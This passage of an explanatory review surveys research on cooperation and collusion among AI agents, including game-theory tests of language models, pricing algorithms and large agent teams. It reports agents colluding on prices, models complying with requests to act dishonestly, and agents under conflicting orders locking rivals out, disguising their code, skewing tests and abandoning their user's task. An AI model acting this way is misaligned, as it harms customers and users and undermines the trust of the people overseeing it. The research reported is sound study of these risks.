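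Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with its own copy. The agents trained against the copying rival earned the same high profits as a successful agent trained against the undercutting rival. To tell them apart, the researchers duplicated a running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's behavior in the two versions. The agent trained against the copying rival did not react, so a newcomer could undercut it freely. The one trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full. Only four of nine training runs produced agents that made such a cut unprofitable, and even against these, a cut of up to 5% was typically still profitable.

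A full price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and would have been profitable. No language model learned to wage one, because the models almost never tried it, and training can only strengthen behaviour that an agent sometimes produces. Simple Q-learners, which try every action at random, did learn to wage price wars, though slowly. When the researchers forced price wars into the language models' training, the models learned them, but in three of four runs they used them only in situations similar to the forced ones. A language model's habits can therefore limit what it learns from reward training, even when the same training easily removes its habit of cooperating.

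## Language models tested in social dilemmas without further training

To measure how a language model plays a game without training it on that game, researchers can give it the rules and payoffs and count its choices. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, for example, the model chooses its next move in a Prisoner's Dilemma from a prompt that labels the actions J and F and lists the points for each outcome, the number of rounds and the moves so far.

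The model's weights don't change during these tests, so the points it earns in a game are not rewards in the reinforcement learning sense. The model can adapt in context during a game, but that adaptation doesn't carry over to the next one. The tests therefore measure how a model responds to incentives described to it. Researchers can easily run them on many models and under many conditions, but the tests can't show which part of a model's training produced its behaviour.

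### Changing the rules of a one-shot game

*CoopEval* compares ways of making cooperation worthwhile for models that care only about their own points. The prompts tell them to maximise those points and give the actions meaningless labels. The six models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They play four games:

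- a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1
- a public goods game, in which the game multiplies three players' contributions by 1.5 and divides the total equally
- a Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds

When each game was played only once, the modern models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but less often in the public goods game. The researchers then added one mechanism at a time.

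When a game is repeated, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Against a partner that plays Grim Trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always cooperates earns 10 points on average, while one who defects from the start earns 7.

With reputation, players change partners every round but see what their new partner did in the last three rounds. A player who defects may then lose the cooperation of later partners. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps players tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment.

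With mediation, players can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a published rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their actions, as in the earlier experiments with learning agents. The models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

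The next table shows the average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The averages cover every combination of the six models, so they come mostly from mixed groups.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
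| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In theory, repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation, although everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under each. The differences in the table therefore depend on how the models used each mechanism. Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts did little better than mediation or repetition.

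Reputation worked worst, and the models didn't use it as the theory suggests. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. In a further test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated more under reputation when future rounds became less likely, even though that weakens the incentive to cooperate.

Some models also cooperated too readily. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely over three repetitions.

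The researchers also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7% to 2%, as the more cooperative models disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more, because models that used the mechanism poorly lost users. This calculation assumes that the models' behaviour stays fixed and that someone enforces the contracts and runs the mediator without charge.

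Information about the partner can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that modern models defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but six of the nine models tested switched to full cooperation when the similarity score they were given for their partner reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. This makes sense if similar players tend to make the same choice. With *CoopEval*'s payoffs, a player whose partner matches its choice with probability s expects 2s from cooperating and 3 − 2s from defecting, so cooperation is better when s is above 75%. But a similarity score isn't a probability, and not every model behaved this way. Claude's cooperation peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell to zero as the score rose further.

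### Contributions that ignore the risk

A group of models may cooperate well without responding to the incentives. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, the players each privately put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

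An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does better by contributing nothing if p is below one half, and by meeting the target exactly if p is above one half. At a 10% risk, for example, contributing nothing leaves each player with an average of 36 units.

The researchers ran ten games at each of 11 risk levels, with six copies of the same model in each game. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, paid much more.

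| Model | Average paid at zero risk | Same, when told only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Share of best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

The payments at zero risk are the most telling, because neither caution nor concern for others can explain them. A cautious player might reasonably pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but at zero risk a contribution lowers the player's own payoff and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues describe the behaviour as a default, in which the models, given a target, paid their share of it.

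The default didn't depend on the prompt's hints about an equal split or on words such as "disaster". Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of the payments at zero risk, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at 10% risk to paying a full share at 90%. When asked separately, three models, including Claude and Gemini, could usually identify which of two strategies paid more at a given risk, but they contributed about the same amount regardless.

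The models did respond to their partners, so the phrase "without adaptation" is a little too strong. When Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted players, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. But no model consistently played the best response. Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the target was already safe or out of reach. Arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

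Fixed habits also caused problems in mixed groups. Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so six copies collected 108 units and missed the target. Six copies of Gemini always reached it, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group typically collected 118 units and succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that included Grok usually succeeded because it contributed more than its share, which led most of the other models to contribute less.

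A model that cooperates by default will keep cooperating when payoffs change, even if that means contributing to a target that is no longer worthwhile. A designer who alters the incentives may see no change in its behaviour.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

The claim that reasoning undermines cooperation comes largely from tests of OpenAI's first reasoning models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had groups of seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each player could contribute up to 20 tokens per round and could join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. Four models without built-in reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) similarly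 found that o1 cooperated and punished less than GPT-4o, and that it reduced cooperation in mixed groups.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 12.6 at the highest, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0, below the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment is a likely reason, because each token spent on it destroys three more.

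Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is fairer than comparing different models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes two such comparisons. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5% with it. In *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning.

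Newer models don't consistently cooperate less either. In the same study, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The gap between the most and least cooperative models is less reliable because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other.

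de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested more recent reasoning models in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 52–57% of rounds, compared with 43–57% for three older models from the same companies. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous scripted partner and 18% with an extortionate one. They were therefore quite willing to cooperate, but not with everyone.

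De Melo and colleagues also included a game in which cooperating is always best for both players. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. Some defection by older models therefore reflects a failure to understand the game. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers asked only the newer ones to explain every decision in the main experiment.

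The newer models differed most in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but in the comparison of developers, Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the last round of the ten-round games. An opponent that knew which model it faced could exploit this behavior.

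Cooperation may depend more on how far ahead a model looks than on how much it reasons. According to *SODE* (2026), reasoning models often calculated the payoffs for a single turn and defected, even though the game continued. They cooperated more with generous partners when the prompt emphasised the long run.

Other recent results are mixed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping others, yet OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across all eight models, capability and performance were barely correlated (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

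### Recognising the game

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may repeat what people have written about it. Removing the game's name isn't enough to prevent this. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) gave models the rules of an unnamed coordination game, and the models could identify the type of game and predict how play would settle. Models sometimes recognize the game even when it is presented as an everyday story. In *Framing the Game* (2025), 16.5% to 70.5% of a model's justifications mentioned game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the model.

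*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about such games rather than repeat the literature. They face unfamiliar opponents, explain how they adapt, and play in very different styles, although their training data presumably included the same texts. These differences in style show that recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it, but they could come from differences in training rather than from reasoning. The models' written explanations also may not reflect how they chose their moves.

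Disguising the game has had limited effects so far. De Melo and colleagues presented it as a choice between a green and a blue investment project, and the newer models still clearly reciprocated. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models still cooperated more than people do when the choices were relabelled blue and yellow. These results suggest that the game's famous name isn't the main cause of cooperation, but a model can recognise a payoff table under any labels.

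### Numbers, wording and real users

Language models respond to meaningful changes in payoffs, but also to changes that shouldn't affect their choices. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), they were more selfish on average under harsher payoffs than under milder ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by the same factor, which keeps their relative sizes the same. Across factors from 0.01 to 1,000, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% and GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied least, between 37% and 45%.

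In the same experiment, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. The researchers couldn't explain why, but some models may have misidentified the selfish action because the game stated its payoffs as penalties to minimise.

The amount of history a model is given can affect its cooperation as much as the payoffs do. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt included one past round and in 25% when it included 80. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round regardless of the amount of history. But in the comparison of developers, the same Llama model cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, so readers can learn little about a model from a single cooperation rate unless they also know the prompt.

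A model gains or loses nothing when a prompt awards it points. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced abstract games with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on realistic AI risks. These scenarios are more relevant, but their stakes still exist only in the prompt. The researchers also measured how models' choices varied with the framing and order of the prompt.

Many tests don't state a goal for the model, so they measure its default behavior, but a model working for a real user also has that user's goals to pursue. In Huynh and colleagues' game, telling Claude to care only about its own payoff cut its contribution at zero risk from about 20 units to almost nothing, and a user's instructions could have just as large an effect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites an experiment in which language models complied with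 79–98% of requests to act dishonestly on someone's behalf, compared with 42% for people. A model that cooperates by default may therefore defect if its user would profit from defection and asks for it.

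## Evidence from deployed systems: pricing algorithms and teams of AI agents

Pricing software is the closest thing in the real economy to the self-interested agents in these experiments. Rival firms' programs each set prices to raise their own firm's profit, interact repeatedly and usually have access to each other's prices. Such software was already common in 2015, when over a third of the sellers in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. If these programs learn to cooperate, they will keep prices high and customers will pay more.

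### A Prisoner's Dilemma between sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, repeatedly set prices at the same time. When both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can gain in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93.

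The demand formula gives the following profits per period if each seller chooses one of these two prices:

| Seller's price | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 0.34, S = 0.12, T = 0.37 and P = 0.22. The table doesn't include customers. When both prices rise from 1.47 to 1.93, customers lose about 0.39 per period, by the usual measure of consumer benefit for this kind of demand. The two sellers together gain 0.23. The loss is larger than the gain partly because some customers stop buying.

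### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues' sellers were independent Q-learners with individual rewards. Each chose among 15 prices based on what both had charged in the previous period, so each had 225 possible situations and 3,375 values to estimate. They began with random prices and explored less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

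To measure how far the sellers got, they used

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning speeds and exploration schedules tested. In the setting studied most closely, it was 85%, or a profit of about 0.32 per period. Nobody had told the sellers to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

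The researchers then forced one trained seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other seller responded by cutting its own price, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the price war cost the undercutting seller more than it had gained.

Two further tests fit the theory of repeated games. When the discount factor was 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from sellers having only 15 prices to choose from. Sellers without memory, which can't punish a rival for cutting prices, also made only modest gains. Grim Trigger could sustain the monopoly price in this market if the discount factor were above about 0.4, but the researchers never saw sellers use it, since one accidental price cut during exploration would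 have trapped both in a price war.

Markets with more sellers were only slightly more competitive. The gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. A seller that entered and left at random disrupted collusion more than any other change. The gain then fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable.

### Does punishment hold the prices up?

High prices alone don't establish collusion, because they can also result from incomplete learning. Some Q-learners, for example, cooperate only because they explore too little. One cause of incomplete learning is that ordinary Q-learning updates only the value of the price just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations by Asker and colleagues in which this feature led to high prices. When short-sighted sellers also updated the values of prices they hadn't charged, prices fell to the competitive level.

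In reply, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that Asker and colleagues' sellers explored mechanically, whereas sellers that explore at random do learn to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that high prices sometimes arise without collusion, even in markets where collusion is impossible. As evidence that the original sellers were colluding, they point out that those sellers punished price cuts and charged less when they gave less weight to future profits.

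Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested that evidence on 1,024 newly trained pairs of sellers. They reproduced the high prices and the price war after a forced cut, and a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But forcing a seller to raise its price set off the same price war. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from every possible starting point, so in those pairs prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

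This isn't conclusive, because a rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices can still deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had also found that prices always recovered, and saw this as a sign of robust cooperation. They noted that after a small cut, both prices first fell further, which is hard to explain if they were simply drifting back to a resting point.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's profit calculation is more damaging. In the standard test, a seller undercuts its rival once and then returns to its old strategy, so it suffers the whole price war. A cleverer seller would plan its later prices around the rival's reaction. The researchers calculated the best such plan against each frozen rival and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy.

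Calvano and colleagues had reported that their sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit on average. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, that figure covers changes to a single move, not a whole plan. Their own main experiment also used a fixed training length, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained sellers until their strategies were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with five pairs, a small sample, the best plan still gained 10.4%. The price war therefore seems to deter simple undercutting, but the sellers seem to miss better plans because they have stopped exploring.

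The sellers also did badly when paired with sellers they had not trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). Prices scored 0.67 when the two sellers had trained together and 0.13 when they came from different pairs. Like the Hanabi players with private conventions, each seller had learned to work with one partner. In Calvano and colleagues' version of this test, the sellers kept learning after they were re-paired. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered, but the recovery took tens of thousands of periods.

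A regulator could therefore try to stop such sellers by disturbing the pairing, for instance by making it easier for new firms to enter. Finer price steps might also help. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.23. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that tests for punishment can miss prices that stay high without any retaliation.

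### Other algorithms, including language models

Much of this debate concerns Q-learning, a simple algorithm, but the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms use it to set prices. The review also cites work in which collusion broke down when trained sellers moved from their training environment to the market.

Better algorithms could make collusion more or less likely. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced learners sometimes learned to collude much faster than Q-learners, and that their strategies were best responses to each other. But *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which a seller with a neural network exploited a slower Q-learner instead of colluding with it. Similar mismatches could arise in real markets, since competitors won't necessarily buy equally good software.

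Language models can reach high prices without a long training period. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight AI agents, each seeking its own profit, sold goods that cost them 10 wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

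This differs from Tran and Yu's experiment, in which a small Qwen model that was trained against a copy of itself set prices close to the competitive level. Those sellers learned from their profits, whereas Anthropic's agents may have relied on what they already knew about price wars. One of Anthropic's agents warned in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's profit margins. Anthropic also suggests that agents built on similar models act alike, which makes natural competition disappear. It doesn't report forcing an agent to undercut the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether their collusion would survive a rival determined to do so.

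### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins (pump price minus wholesale cost) changed.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in measures such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed several of these changes at about the same time.

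Adoption raised margins only where a station had competitors. In local markets with two stations, margins rose when both adopted the software but not when only one did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors should have benefited too.

The rise in margins still doesn't show that the algorithms learned to collude, because the researchers could see prices but not the programs that set them. A simple rule written by a programmer could produce the same pattern. If both stations automatically match any price cut within minutes, neither can win many customers by cutting its price, so both can keep prices high. Margins would then rise only when both stations adopted such programs, as they did in the data.

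Slow learning is another difficulty. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers took about 850,000 periods to settle. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the German stations changed their prices about once an hour, and at that rate 850,000 changes would take 97 years. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but strategies learned that way did badly against unfamiliar rivals. The stations may have used faster learners, or programs that didn't learn at all. In either case, the Q-learning experiments don't explain the higher margins.

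### What the law prohibits

*Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion in US law requires an agreement between the parties. Firms that keep prices high without communicating are generally acting lawfully, and the same goes for algorithms that never communicate. Customers may therefore have no legal remedy against two programs that have separately learned to avoid a price war.

The US cases so far have involved alleged agreements between people or firms. In *Topkins*, sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, over the software's use of the landlords' private data. The department proposed a settlement in November 2025 that would restrict that use. Neither case depended on whether independent programs had learned to cooperate on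 their own.

Anthropic's two versions of the pricing game fall on different sides of this line. In one, the agents settled on minimum prices in private messages, which looks much like an agreement, although no person made it. In the other, they matched prices on a public list, which looks like the tacit coordination that the law generally permits. A ban on communication between pricing agents would have stopped the private price-setting but not the public price matching.

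### A thousand agents with one goal

Agents that work for one owner have no profits to compete for, but they have to divide the work without losing track of it. Recent teams have become very large. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

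The agents had a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and a sketch of the proof. They also received 47 smaller results that an earlier team had proved. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was prompted to split up the work, and the helpers were prompted to expect assignments from it. They got no other guidance on how to organise themselves.

The software provided much of the remaining structure. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, with its own copy of the files. Agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work in a shared database designed for many of them to write to at once. When an agent submitted a proof, an automatic grader checked it.

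Anthropic's earlier project shows how much such structure can matter. Its first attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving them to a platform called Prove2Me solved this without changing their goal. The platform kept a map of which statements depended on which, and agents could query it to find what was ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite each other's work.

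The newer team succeeded without Prove2Me, but it used a stronger model and had the shared database, so the two runs don't show how much each of these contributed. They also don't show what the lead added, because there was no comparison with a team of equals. The task was unusually suitable for a large team because it divides into many parts and a computer can check each one, so an agent can't pass off useless work as a contribution.

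There is no sign that this team cooperated because each agent had its own reward. Reward-based training may have made the model better at teamwork, as the collective reward did for *Avalon-M1*, but during the run the agents followed instructions within a structure built for them.

### How teams fail

Instructions alone did much less in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. It told some teams only to form groups and work together, and gave others prescribed roles or a chief executive who handed out tasks. These differences hardly mattered, and all the games were bad.

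The choice of model mattered more. Teams of older models made many conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent, both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that agents cooperate well or that they hardly cooperate at all. Similarly, Atif and colleagues' predators caught plenty of prey without coordinating, so their success was not evidence of cooperation.

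Teams do better when their members don't depend on each other. In another test, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings in a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The team's members had also built tools and specialised without being assigned roles.

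Agents built on the same model can also fail together. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, they sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent could get ahead by asking more often, but because they all tried this, almost no jobs got through. The agents had the same owner, but they still faced a social dilemma because each had its own jobs to finish.

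Conflicting orders can even lead agents to work against each other. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

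Each model went through 120 of these conflicts. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. Stronger models were not always less aggressive, as some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a speed contest between the programming languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

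These agents came into conflict because their instructions made each one's success depend on the others' failure, not because they wanted to harm each other. Better instructions would have prevented the conflict. Limiting their permissions might have too, since they could lock each other out only because they had full control of the machine.

A single shared goal avoids that kind of conflict but doesn't guarantee good management. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the video game Minecraft, where they were told to build a thriving civilisation. They cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point in 90 seconds, then spent much of the run rationing food in crowded shelters. They also set up written rules, permits and a ration ledger. Their leader was an agent named Ada, apparently because that name came first in the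 software's directory. Like the 0.9 lever in the coordination game, the first name on the list was something all the agents could pick out without discussion.

### Agents that trade for different people

Agents with different owners have also traded real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Anthropic based the instructions for each person's agent on these answers and gave the agent $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without checking with their owners.

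The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all the markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

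A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. If the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $75, any price in between would create a joint gain of $45. The seller would get $35 of that gain at $65, but only $8 at $38. Both deals are cooperative, but Opus, the stronger agent, would have won most of the gain for the seller.

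The owners could hardly tell the two models' deals apart, rating them almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The model mattered more than the owner's instructions about style. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of a sale or, after accounting for the asking price, on what it earned.

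Conditions in the market favored cooperation. All the agents were Claude models, their owners were colleagues, and Anthropic supplied the money. Anthropic also settled the payments by adjusting the value of each person's gift card, so agents could bargain hard but could not profit from breaking a deal, for example by taking the goods and then refusing to pay.
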